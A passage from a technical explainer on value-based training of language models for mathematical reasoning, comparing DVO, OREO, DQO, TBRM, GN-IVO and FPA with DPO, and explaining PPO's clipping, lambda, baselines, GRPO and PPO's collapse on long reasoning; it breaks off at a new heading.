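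Zhang and colleagues also tracked the log-ratios of correct solutions during training. These rose steadily under DVO but fell under DPO, even as the gap between correct and incorrect solutions widened under DPO. DVO's targets should produce this rise, but it is weaker evidence about why DVO scores higher. DPO-Positive and the extra fine-tuning term from Pang and colleagues also counteract the fall, so comparing DVO with either would show how much of its lead remains once DPO no longer has this problem.

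Finally, Zhang and colleagues present one correct and one incorrect solution, with each step coloured by its log-ratio after DVO training. The wrong steps had low log-ratios. They conclude that the trained model can identify faulty reasoning, which is too much to draw from one example. An error-finding test such as ProcessBench would measure how often low log-ratios identify wrong steps.

### Online training and newer models

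DVO's strongest competitors are online methods, but the preprint doesn't compare it with PPO or GRPO. In the final version, Zhang and colleagues describe DVO as "competitive to online GRPO but with higher sample efficiency", meaning that it reaches roughly equal accuracy with fewer samples. Whether it uses fewer depends on what counts as a sample. With the preprint's settings, a search can add five steps in each of 80 iterations, or up to 400 steps per problem. That is as much text as 50 full solutions, but the policy trains on at most eight solutions. GRPO commonly generates eight solutions per problem and trains on all of them. DVO may well need fewer training examples but generate more text.

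*DeepSeekMath* reports GRPO results for the same 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. GRPO raised its accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, while DVO reached 85.2% and 47.6%. The comparison is rough because the GRPO run used about 144,000 questions, three rounds of DVO used at most 30,000, and the test conditions differed.

The starting scores in these two experiments differ by 1.5 and 2.4 points, although the model is nominally the same. The gap is much wider for Llama. In the model card for Llama 3 (2024), Meta reported 93.0% on GSM8K and 50.4% on MATH for the 70-billion-parameter model, which is better than Zhang and colleagues' version after DVO. The scores are not directly comparable, because Meta put worked examples in its prompts and Zhang and colleagues did not. Still, training a model to answer in at most eight steps may have reduced its accuracy,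 and part of DVO's improvement could come from regaining it. This wouldn't favour DVO over the other methods, because they all started from the same models.

These models are also well behind those of 2026. Wang and colleagues, who developed TPPO, trained Qwen3-8B-Base and tested it on 500 of the MATH problems. It solved 54.3% before training, 79.6% after GRPO and 85.4% after TPPO. Llama-3-8B solved 26.5% of the full set after DVO. On ARC-Challenge, the Qwen model reached 93.0% with GRPO, against 81.7% for Llama with DVO. Most of this difference comes from the underlying models and is not evidence about the merits of DVO. But it means nobody knows whether DVO would keep its lead on a model that already solves most of the test problems.

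It is also unclear how DVO would handle longer solutions. The Qwen models could write up to 24,000 tokens in the tests, but DVO's search stops at eight steps. Splitting a solution of that length into eight steps would average 3,000 tokens per step, so a single value would cover many separate decisions. A deeper search with short steps would avoid this but need far more sampling.

Zhang and colleagues released their code, but no other group appears to have published a replication by December 2026. Later papers on similar methods use different baselines. Wang, Li and colleagues compared their squared-error method with GRPO and an earlier method that fits whole responses. Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Normalized Implicit Value Optimization for Language Models*, also learn step values without a critic. They discuss two other methods based on soft Q-learning as the closest earlier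 work and leave out DVO.

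## Which other methods train a model to match values?

DVO treats its estimated values as fixed numbers. Several related methods start from the same soft Bellman equation but learn the values while the policy trains, or read them from the policy itself. To keep their formulas short, let $\ell_t$ be the policy's log-ratio at step $t$, multiplied by $\beta$:

$$\ell_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

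### Training the policy and the values together

Offline Reasoning Optimization (OREO), the method that Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a value network $V_\phi$ alongside the policy. It adds up the soft Bellman equation from each token to the end of the solution, so the value at that point should equal the outcome $R$ minus all the remaining log-ratios. The value network learns to predict this quantity:

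$$\mathcal{L}_V(\phi) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\Big(V_\phi(s_t) - R + \sum_{i \ge t} \ell_i\Big)^2$$

The policy's loss contains the same squared difference, but the update changes only the log-ratio of the current token:

$$\mathcal{L}_\pi(\theta) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\Big(V_\phi(s_t) - R + \ell_t + \mathrm{sg}\Big[\sum_{i > t} \ell_i\Big]\Big)^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$$

Here sg ("stop gradient") marks a value held constant during the update. Without it, the last token would appear in the squared terms of all the earlier tokens and receive far larger updates than the first. The last term is an extra KL penalty that stabilises training.

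Without that extra penalty, both losses are zero when the policy is optimal and the network predicts its soft values, so OREO has no built-in mismatch between average and soft values. The network starts by learning averages, because all the log-ratios are zero at first, and its targets change as the policy changes.

OREO divides credit differently from DVO. Its first update changes each step's log-probability in proportion to $R - V(s_t)$, the outcome minus the value before the step. For the four steps of the wrong solution to $\sqrt{x+6} = x$, that gives −0.60, −0.80, −0.75 and −0.10, where DVO's targets were +0.20, −0.05, −0.65 and −0.10. OREO barely penalises the step after the sign error, but it heavily penalises the useful steps before it and relies on correct solutions to restore their credit, which makes its updates noisier. But an error in $V(s_t)$ shifts the credit of every possible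 next step equally, so their ranking doesn't change, whereas an error in one of DVO's values can rank a bad step above a good one.

Wang and colleagues compared OREO with preference training, using stored solutions that each model had written to the GSM8K and MATH training problems. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, GSM8K | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, MATH | DeepSeekMath 7B, GSM8K | DeepSeekMath 7B, MATH |
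|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 73.5 | 47.5 | 82.9 | 46.8 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 74.9 | 50.3 | 83.6 | 47.2 |
| DPO | 74.4 | 49.2 | 82.4 | 47.2 |
| KTO | 73.4 | 48.3 | 82.5 | 46.9 |
| OREO | 77.3 | 52.5 | 85.9 | 49.2 |

OREO scores 2.0 to 2.4 points higher than the best other method in every column. On the DeepSeek model, it gained 3.0 and 2.4 points over the starting scores, close to the 3.8 and 3.2 that DVO gained from a slightly weaker start. Wang and colleagues also tested whether OREO's lead lasts when every method gets three rounds of fresh solutions, a question that the DVO comparison leaves open for DVO. OREO stayed ahead in every round, while rejection sampling had almost stopped improving by the third.

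They also tested OREO on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. In environments outside the training data, a 2-billion-parameter model completed 79.1% of tasks after OREO and 69.4% after DPO, a difference of 13 tasks out of 134. In familiar environments, it completed 80.7% after OREO, 79.3% after rejection sampling and 64.3% after DPO. Learning from failures seems to have helped mainly in unfamiliar environments.

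OREO can treat a token, a reasoning step or a whole response as one action. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the response-level version did worse than the token-level one on mathematics. The step-level version did about as well as the token-level one, and slightly better on GSM8K. All three versions use squared error, need no pairs and have a value network, so comparing them gives better evidence for assigning credit below the response level than comparing OREO with DPO would, though it gives no reason to prefer steps to tokens.

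### What the value network adds

A separate value network may also evaluate steps better than the policy's log-ratios do. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a solution wrongly concludes that "Betty now has \$50 + \$30 = \$80". The network's value fell from 0.816 to 0.385 at this step, while the log-ratios changed much less. In a harder example from MATH, the network ranked the correct next step higher, but the log-ratios did not. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the policy scores every possible next token from one internal summary of the text so far, whereas the value network processes the text with the new step included. Two examples can't establish how often the difference matters.

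After training, the value network can also help choose between candidate steps. In a beam search, the policy keeps $B$ partial solutions, writes $B$ possible next steps for each, and keeps the $B$ results with the highest values. With $B = 7$, accuracy rose by 11.4% on GSM8K and 17.9% on 500 MATH problems, compared with always writing the most probable token. These gains are relative, so 77.3% on GSM8K would become about 86%. The search uses far more computation than writing one solution, because it generates 49 candidate steps for every seven it keeps. On ALFWorld, choosing the highest-valued of five possible actions also raised the success rate considerably, and sampling more than five added little.

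### Correcting for stale data

*Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization*, by Ji, Liu and colleagues, presented nearly the same losses two months before OREO. Direct Q-function optimisation (DQO) is based on soft actor-critic, which trains separate networks for action values, state values and the policy. Ji and colleagues remove the action-value network by writing the action value as $\beta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) + V_\phi(s)$.

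They then make two corrections. The stored solutions come from the reference model, so a value network trained on them learns what that model would achieve, not what the current policy would. DQO therefore multiplies the losses for each solution $y$ by an importance weight:

$$w(y) = \min\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},\; e\right)$$

If the policy has become half as likely to write a solution, that solution counts half as much, and weights are capped at $e$ (about 2.7) so that a few solutions don't dominate. The second correction concerns bootstrapping, or judging a step by the network's own later predictions instead of the observed outcome. A setting $\lambda$ controls how much each counts, and at $\lambda = 1$ only the outcome does. DQO worked best at $\lambda = 1$, where its losses are the same as OREO's except that they add importance weights and drop the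 extra KL penalty.

DQO outperformed DPO with two 7-billion-parameter models. The Qwen model, which had first learned to write long solutions, reached 74.2% on MATH with DQO, 71.4% with rejection sampling and 68.2% with DPO. With Gemma, a weaker general model, DQO scored 24.9% and DPO 23.2%. On GSM8K, DQO beat DPO by about one point with both models.

With Gemma, DQO's lead over DPO depends on the corrections. When Ji and colleagues removed the importance weights from the policy's loss, DQO's accuracy was at most 58.7% on GSM8K and 22.0% on MATH, below DPO's 63.5% and 23.2%. Lowering $\lambda$ to just 0.95 also put DQO behind DPO on both tests. A method that matches values can therefore perform worse than preference training if those values describe an outdated policy or rely too much on an inaccurate network.

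Direct reward optimisation (DRO), another 2024 method, uses the same kind of losses but treats the whole response as one action. On MATH, DQO beat DRO by 7.3 points with the Qwen model and by 0.3 with Gemma. The Qwen model's solutions are much longer, so these results fit the idea that assigning credit to smaller parts of a solution matters more when solutions are long, although the two models also differ in other ways.

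Rewards for intermediate steps added little. Ji and colleagues sampled 20 continuations from points in each failed solution and, if any succeeded, gave every step before that point a share of the full reward. Gemma's accuracy rose from 64.5% to 65.0% on GSM8K and from 24.9% to 25.2% on MATH. When the model sampled its answers instead of always choosing the most probable token, the MATH score fell slightly. This rule often accepts faulty steps, as the any-of-eight rule for automatic labels does, which may be why it helped so little. It also changes the goal, because a four-step solution that fails only at the last step earns three quarters of the reward for a correct one.

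### Training the critic first

OREO and DQO train two networks that keep changing each other's targets, which can make training unstable. Direct advantage-based policy optimisation (*DAPO*; Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, NeurIPS version) shares DVO's loss and avoids this problem by finishing the critic's training before the policy's training starts.

DAPO also stands for Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization, an unrelated online variant of GRPO from the same year. In papers, a baseline called "DAPO" is often the online method.

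In Liu and colleagues' procedure, the starting model writes 128 solutions to each of 7,500 MATH problems, and they keep six per problem with correct and incorrect ones as balanced as possible. The same model then writes 16 continuations from every step. The critic learns to predict the share that succeed. These continuations also supply several alternative next steps from the same point, and the critic scores each one. A step's estimated advantage is its score minus the average score of the alternatives:

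$$\hat{A}(s, a_i) = V_\phi(s \circ a_i) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} V_\phi(s \circ a_j)$$

Training skips any point where the best and worst alternatives differ by less than 0.1, since the critic's errors could easily reverse such a small gap. Comparing alternatives keeps the size of the difference, which preference training between steps discards. However, it takes a lot of computation, as a single problem with six ten-step solutions requires 960 continuations.

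The method doesn't avoid the mismatch between average and soft values, but its derivation makes average values a reasonable choice. Liu and colleagues ask how much a new policy $\pi$ would improve on the reference model at a state $s$, counting the penalty:

$$\mathcal{I}_s(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[A^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,a) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}\right]$$

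This formula uses the ordinary advantage, based on average outcomes under the reference model. This is the basis of their guarantee that, with exact advantages and full coverage of states and steps, the squared-error fit never has a lower expected reward than the reference model, whether or not the penalty is counted.

Fitting impossible targets can sacrifice only a little improvement. In the earlier example with a good, a middling and a poor step, the largest possible improvement at that point is 0.134, and the squared-error fit achieves 0.129. That example uses $\beta = 0.1$, but Liu and colleagues used 0.01 or 0.02, which puts the targets much further from any real policy. Their critic is also approximate, so the guarantee explains why the method can work but does not apply to their experiments.

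In their main results, Liu and colleagues compare each model only with its starting point, so these results don't show whether the method beats DPO. Some of the models are stronger than those in the DVO experiments. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct rose from 82.9% to 84.7% on MATH, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning, rose from 83.4% to 84.9%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 4.2 points on MATH but lost 2.9 on Minerva Math, a test of university-level problems. A second round, with the improved policy as the new reference model, added 3.7 points on MATH for one model and 1.0 for another.

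### Reading the values from the policy

A value network takes memory and can be wrong, so later methods try to do without one. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, found a place for the starting value inside the policy. Before a language model outputs probabilities, it gives every possible next token a raw score $z_\theta$. Adding the same number to all the scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, so their overall level is normally unused. Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization (TBRM) uses the level at the first token to store the soft value of the question:

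$$V_\theta(x) = \beta \log \sum_a e^{z_\theta(x,a)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{TBRM}} = \Big(V_\theta(x) - R + \sum_t \ell_t\Big)^2$$

This method is the response-level version of OREO without the value network. Unlike DPO, it doesn't need the starting value to cancel between two responses, so one response per question is enough.

TBRM has no separate condition for each step, yet Yuan and colleagues prove that it can find a nearly optimal policy. They assume that the network can represent the optimal action values and that the training data cover the states that candidate policies reach. Their bound on how far the policy falls short of optimal grows roughly as $H^{1.5}/\sqrt{n}$, where $H$ is the length of the response and $n$ is the number of training responses. Many researchers would have expected the data needed to grow exponentially with length, because the probabilities of whole responses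 can differ enormously between policies. The result weakens the claim that response-level training loses credit assignment altogether, because enough varied responses can supply it. But keeping the same bound for responses ten times as long still takes about a thousand times as many examples.

Yuan and colleagues trained on newly sampled responses, although their theory also covers stored ones. When each method sampled one response per question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 42.9% on six mathematics tests with TBRM and 41.9% with PPO. With four responses, the model averaged 45.4% with TBRM and 44.1% with GRPO. One-response TBRM used a third less memory than PPO, and its training steps were about three times as fast as those of four-response GRPO. The experiments did not compare TBRM with DPO, and they limited training responses to 2,048 tokens.

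*Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) has since applied TBRM to arithmetic. One reason it gives is the double-sampling problem, in which an unbiased update needs two independent samples of the next state. This problem does not arise in written reasoning, where each step leads to exactly one next state, so it is a weak reason to prefer TBRM there.

Choi and colleagues keep conditions on partial solutions but remove the unknown starting value by comparing solutions in a group. Their method, group-normalised implicit value optimisation (GN-IVO), samples $K$ solutions to a question and cuts them all after the same number of steps, chosen at random. Let $u_k$ be the sum of solution $k$'s log-ratios up to the cut, without the factor $\beta$. The loss is

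$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \log \frac{e^{u_k}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}, \qquad w_k = \frac{e^{R_k/\beta}}{\sum_j e^{R_j/\beta}}$$

The starting value is the same for the whole group, so it cancels. For two complete solutions, one right and one wrong, the GN-IVO loss with a small $\beta$ is almost the same as the DPO loss with DPO's own $\beta$ set to 1. So GN-IVO is close to preference training, extended from pairs to groups and from complete solutions to partial ones.

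Choi and colleagues prove that the loss recovers the soft values, up to a constant that does not affect the policy. Their proof uses weights of $e^{R_k/\beta}$. In practice they divide each weight by the group's total for stability, as above, which changes the result. Suppose two openings lead to success 20% and 10% of the time, with $K = 2$ and $\beta = 0.1$. The first opening's probability should grow about twice as much as the second's under the loss in the proof, but only about 1.2 times as much under the practical loss. Larger groups reduce this difference between the losses because their totals vary less.

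In online training on MATH, GN-IVO beat both preference training and GRPO. Averaged over five mathematics tests, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 19.8% after GN-IVO, 17.8% after GRPO and 13.2% after an online form of DPO. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the averages were 35.4%, 32.4% and 30.8% in the same order. Three of the tests have 30 or 40 questions, so a single question can account for a lead of 3.3 or 2.5 points on one of them. The online DPO runs used two responses per question, while GN-IVO and GRPO both used the same, larger number.

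In the same experiments, OREO left the Llama model's average at 14.4%, where it had started, and raised the Qwen model's only from 29.4% to 30.3%, slightly less than online DPO did. This may be partly because OREO had only one response per question. Choi and colleagues also blame the difficulty of learning accurate values over long solutions, and their tests on text generation support this explanation. On three such tasks, with two models each, OREO always scored below DRO, which needs a value only for the question. GN-IVO's token-level version beat its whole-response version in five of the six cases. Assigning credit more finely can therefore help when it doesn't require a value network, but it can hurt when it relies on an inaccurate one.

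*VIMPO* (2026) combines a loss on the values that the policy implies with a policy update that needs no critic. Trained on correct-answer rewards, Qwen3-4B-Base scored higher on every test with VIMPO than with two versions of GRPO. On the 2025 AIME competition, it scored 20.8% with VIMPO and 17.6% with GRPO. VIMPO's responses were longer than GRPO's early in training and later became shorter while accuracy stayed higher, so longer reasoning alone does not explain the gain. This comparison did not include DPO either.

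### Shared text in correct and incorrect solutions

All these methods have to learn from failures without damaging the useful text in them. Choi and colleagues (2025) study this problem, which they call gradient entanglement, in *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*. Correct and incorrect solutions share symbols, calculations and whole steps, so an update that suppresses an incorrect solution also suppresses parts of correct ones. Choi and colleagues measured this conflict on three datasets and found it much stronger in MATH than in film reviews or conversations with an assistant. In MATH, the incorrect solutions also produced larger updates than the correct ones.

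Their remedy, Future Policy Approximation (FPA), does not estimate values. It starts from a simple offline method that rewards correct solutions with +1 and incorrect ones with −1, and weights each update by the solution's average probability per token (a geometric mean). An incorrect solution loses influence as it becomes unlikely, but by then the shared text may have suffered. FPA reduces the weight earlier by predicting where the policy is heading:

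$$\hat{\pi}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

This $\lambda$ is unrelated to DQO's. If training has halved a token's probability, $\lambda = 2$ reduces it by a further factor of four before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. In a direct test of the prediction, the policy after 5,000 training steps had a KL divergence of 12.69 from the policy at 20,000 steps, and extrapolation reduced this to 0.67.

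Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 51.8% across seven mathematics benchmarks with FPA, 47.9% with DPO and 46.3% with the simple method. FPA also beat DPO by 3.8 points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and by 1.2 points on a small Llama model. Most of the benefit came from restraining the updates for incorrect solutions. When Oh and colleagues applied the predicted weights only to correct solutions, training collapsed and the Qwen3 model's average fell to 18.6%.

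These runs also include the two variants of DPO that keep the preferred response likely. On Qwen3-4B-Base, DPO-Positive averaged 44.9% and DPO with the extra fine-tuning term averaged 45.3%, both worse than plain DPO. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DPO-Positive was 1.6 points better than plain DPO. An offline adaptation of the method from Brantley and colleagues, which fits whole responses to an estimated soft value, was three points behind DPO on Qwen3-4B-Base and within half a point of it on the other two models. Matching values at the response level therefore does not always beat preference training.

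Step-level preference pairs did not remove the conflict. On the 10,000 pairs from Step-DPO, the Qwen3 model averaged 44.2% with DPO and 47.3% with FPA. Oh and colleagues suggest that good and bad steps still share many tokens. DVO might handle shared text better, because it can give a useful step a positive target even within a failed solution. However, Oh and colleagues did not test any method with separate value targets for each step.

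FPA reached 73% on 500 MATH problems in about three hours, including an hour to generate the data. DAPO, an online method, took about 17 hours on the same hardware.

### The methods side by side

The last column of the table gives each method's lead over DPO in percentage points. The leads come from different models and training data, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Direct comparisons are rare, and in each one the developers' own method won. When Wang and colleagues reimplemented DQO, it scored 2.2 points below their own method, OREO, on GSM8K and 3.1 points below it on MATH. DQO was barely ahead of DPO.

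| Method | Data needed | Networks trained | Granularity | Loss | Lead over DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVO | Search trees, or stored solutions with estimated values | Policy; optional value network beforehand | Step | Squared error against the change in value | GSM8K 3.1 to 8.0; MATH 1.6 to 7.7 |
| OREO | Stored solutions with outcomes | Policy and value network together | Token or step | Squared error in the summed soft Bellman equation | GSM8K 2.9 to 3.5; MATH 2.0 to 3.3 |
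| DQO | Stored solutions with outcomes | Policy and value network together | Token | As OREO, with importance weights | GSM8K about 1; MATH 1.7 to 6.1 |
| Direct advantage-based policy optimisation | Stored solutions and continuations from each step | Critic, then policy | Step | Squared error against the step's advantage | Not in the main results |
| TBRM | One or more new solutions per question | Policy | Response | Squared error in the equation for the whole response | Not tested; 1.3 over GRPO with the 7B model |
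| GN-IVO | A group of new solutions per question | Policy | Token or step | Cross-entropy between group shares | 4.6 to 6.6 over online DPO, five-test average |
| FPA | Stored solutions with outcomes | Policy | Response | Policy gradient weighted by a predicted policy | 1.2 to 3.9, seven-benchmark average |

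## How does PPO use a value model, and where does it fail?

DVO gives the policy a numerical target for each step, whereas PPO uses values only to decide how much to raise or lower each token's probability. In each round, the current policy generates a batch of solutions, and the value model, or critic, predicts the value before every token. PPO combines these predictions with the outcomes to estimate an advantage $\hat{A}_t$ for each token, then makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The critic trains on the same solutions before the next round.

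### The clipped update

The simplest update of this kind moves the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{A}_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\big]$$

This direction is accurate only for the policy that generated the solutions. Generating new solutions takes a lot of compute, so PPO makes several small updates from each batch, and the policy drifts away from the one that generated it, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* reports results on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Repeated updates with no limit on the drift averaged −0.39, worse than random, while PPO averaged 0.82.

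PPO limits the drift through the ratio between the new and old probabilities of each token, $\rho_t = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)$. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big]$$

where "clip" moves any ratio outside the range to its nearest end. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage brings no further gain once it is 1.2 times as likely as before, and a token with a negative advantage brings none once it is 0.8 times as likely. The minimum matters when a token has moved the wrong way. If a good token has become only 0.7 times as likely, the unclipped term is the smaller one, so the update can still raise its probability.

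Clipping limits how much the policy changes in each round, but the policy can still move a long way over hundreds of rounds. The KL penalty could restrain that movement, but the four studies of critics discussed below all set it to zero, so their critics predict average outcomes rather than soft values.

### What lambda does

PPO usually computes advantages by generalised advantage estimation, which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, used to teach simulated robots to walk. The method starts from the predicted change in value at each token:

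$$\delta_t = r_t + V_\phi(s_{t+1}) - V_\phi(s_t)$$

The reward $r_t$ is zero until the last token, where it is the outcome $R$, and the value after the end is zero. The advantage adds up the current and later changes, with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ at each token:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t-1} \lambda^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate predictions cancel, which leaves $\hat{A}_t = R - V_\phi(s_t)$, the outcome minus the predicted value. At $\lambda = 0$ only the change at the current step remains. The table compares three settings of $\lambda$ on the wrong solution of $\sqrt{x+6} = x$. It treats each step as one action and assumes that the critic predicts every value correctly.

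| Step | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares both sides | +0.20 | 0.00 | −0.60 |
| Divides by $x$ | −0.05 | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| Makes the sign error | −0.65 | −0.70 | −0.75 |
| Factorises and answers 2 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

With a perfect critic, $\lambda = 0$ gives each step exactly its own advantage. At $\lambda = 1$, the credit is the same as in OREO's first update, so the useful first step is heavily penalised in this solution. Lower values of $\lambda$ are less noisy because they depend less on how a single solution ended.

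They also depend more on the critic. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) write the same estimate as a weighted average of forecasts that look one token ahead, two tokens ahead, and so on to the end. Every forecast except the last bootstraps, meaning it uses a later prediction, $V_\phi(s_{t+k})$, in place of the outcome.

In language models, $\lambda$ usually applies per token, so the weight on later changes shrinks quickly even when $\lambda$ is close to 1. At the usual 0.95, the weight halves about every 14 tokens, and a change 100 tokens later has a weight of 0.6%. Some newer versions of PPO therefore raise $\lambda$ with the response length $H$, using $\lambda = 1 - 1/(\alpha H)$. For long responses, the outcome then has a weight of about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ at the first token, or 14% when $\alpha = 0.5$.

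### Why a bad baseline is harmless on average

The number that PPO subtracts from the outcome is called a baseline. Let $b(s)$ be any baseline that depends only on the text so far. Its average contribution to the update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big] = b(s) \sum_a \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The first equality holds because $\pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta = \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta$. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. A baseline that is too high therefore lowers every token's advantage by the same amount without changing the expected gradient.

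At $\lambda = 1$, the critic enters the advantage only as a baseline, so even a useless critic leaves the average update correct, and a good one reduces its noise. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out two limits to this guarantee in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*. Errors that cancel on average need not cancel in a finite batch. The proof also covers only the first update after sampling, but PPO makes several. In later updates, a wrong value can change the sign of an advantage, which changes the side on which PPO clips the ratio.

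Bootstrapping loses the guarantee altogether. When $\lambda$ is below 1, the advantage includes $V_\phi(s_{t+1})$, which depends on the token the policy has just chosen, so it can't come outside the sum in the proof. Suppose the policy can take either of two steps, after which one more step finishes the solution. The better step succeeds 90% of the time and the worse one 10%, but the critic predicts 0.4 after the better step and 0.6 after the worse. The average difference in their credit is

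$$(1-\lambda)(0.4 - 0.6) + \lambda(0.9 - 0.1) = \lambda - 0.2$$

Below $\lambda = 0.2$, PPO trains the policy to prefer the worse step. More samples do not correct this bias, which is why Schulman and colleagues consider bias more harmful than variance. They also found, however, that a little bias was worth accepting when the critic was reasonably accurate.

### GRPO and equal credit

The developers of GRPO gave two reasons in *DeepSeekMath* for removing the critic. A critic is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train one that is accurate at every token when only the last token has a reward. GRPO samples $G$ responses to the same question and computes

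$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

for token $t$ of response $i$. The right side does not contain $t$, so every token in a response has the same advantage. If six of ten responses are correct, each token in a correct one gets +0.82 and each token in a wrong one gets −1.22. If all ten have the same reward, every advantage is zero.

These advantages go into the clipped objective from PPO:

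$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_{i,t},\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\hat{A}_{i,t}\big)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $|y_i|$ is the length of response $i$. Dividing by it gives a token in a 1,000-token response a tenth of the influence of a token in a 100-token response. The KL penalty is a separate term. Subtracting it from the reward at each token, as PPO often does, would complicate the calculation of the advantages.

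Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to questions whose rewards vary little. When only one response in ten is correct, that response's tokens get +3.0 instead of the +0.82 above. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out this division but still gives every token in a response equal credit. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version with a process reward model, in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. This version distinguishes between tokens, but it needs another trained scorer.

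### Initialisation bias and a fading reward

PPO with its usual settings can fail badly on long reasoning. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics. Soon after training began, the model's responses became much shorter and its accuracy dropped. It ended at 5.6% accuracy on recent problems from AIME, an American school competition, while the same model trained with GRPO reached 35.8%.

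They trace the collapse to two practices that were standard in earlier work. The first was to start the critic as a copy of a reward model, which had been trained to score complete responses. It gives low scores to unfinished text, so the critic's predictions rose as a response got longer, whether or not the reasoning had improved. As a result, early tokens received advantages that were too high.

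A small calculation shows how this could shorten responses. Suppose the true chance of success is 0.60 whether the model answers now or after another 1,000 tokens, but the critic now predicts only 0.20. Answering at once receives an average credit of about +0.40. If the model continues, the critic's predictions rise by the same 0.40, but spread over 1,000 tokens, and at $\lambda = 0.95$ only the next few dozen tokens contribute much to the credit. Continuing therefore receives a credit of about +0.008, so training favours the early answer.

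The second practice was to use $\lambda = 0.95$ for the critic's own targets as well as for the policy's advantages. The critic minimises

$$\big(V_\phi(s_t) - \hat{V}_t\big)^2, \qquad \hat{V}_t = \hat{A}_t + V_{\phi_{\text{old}}}(s_t)$$

where $V_{\phi_{\text{old}}}$ is the critic before the update. At $\lambda = 1$, the target $\hat{V}_t$ is simply the outcome. At 0.95, the outcome's weight shrinks by 5% with every token of distance, so it is 0.6% after 100 tokens and effectively zero after 1,000. The rest of the target consists of the critic's own predictions, and the start of a long solution learns almost nothing directly from whether the answer was right.

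Yuan and colleagues' value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO) corrects both faults. It first trains the critic on outcomes while the policy stays fixed, then uses $\lambda = 1$ for the critic's targets and a lower $\lambda$ for the policy. Accuracy rose to 41.9%, and the responses no longer collapsed in length. With a longer limit of about 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO reached 48.8%, compared with 38.9% for GRPO.

The evidence for training the critic first is good. After 100 rounds of policy training, accuracy was 20.6% with 50 steps of prior critic training and 30.1% with 100, but only 25.1% with 150. The evidence that the fading reward harmed the critic is weaker. Yuan and colleagues report 29.4% for VC-PPO without separate settings of $\lambda$, but they report the same score with $\lambda = 1$ for both networks. If the two results come from the same setting, they show that the policy does better with a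 lower $\lambda$, not that a lower $\lambda$ hurts the critic.

Accuracy was much higher when the policy used a $\lambda$ below 1. With the critic's targets at $\lambda = 1$, accuracy was 41.3% when the policy used 0.95 and 41.9% when it used 0.99, compared with 29.4% at 1. In these runs, the reduction in noise outweighed the bias. Yuan and colleagues overstate their case, however, when they argue that separate settings add no bias whatever the critic predicts. Their derivation uses the baseline argument to remove the current prediction, $V_\phi(s_t)$, but the later predictions stay in the update.

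### Value flattening

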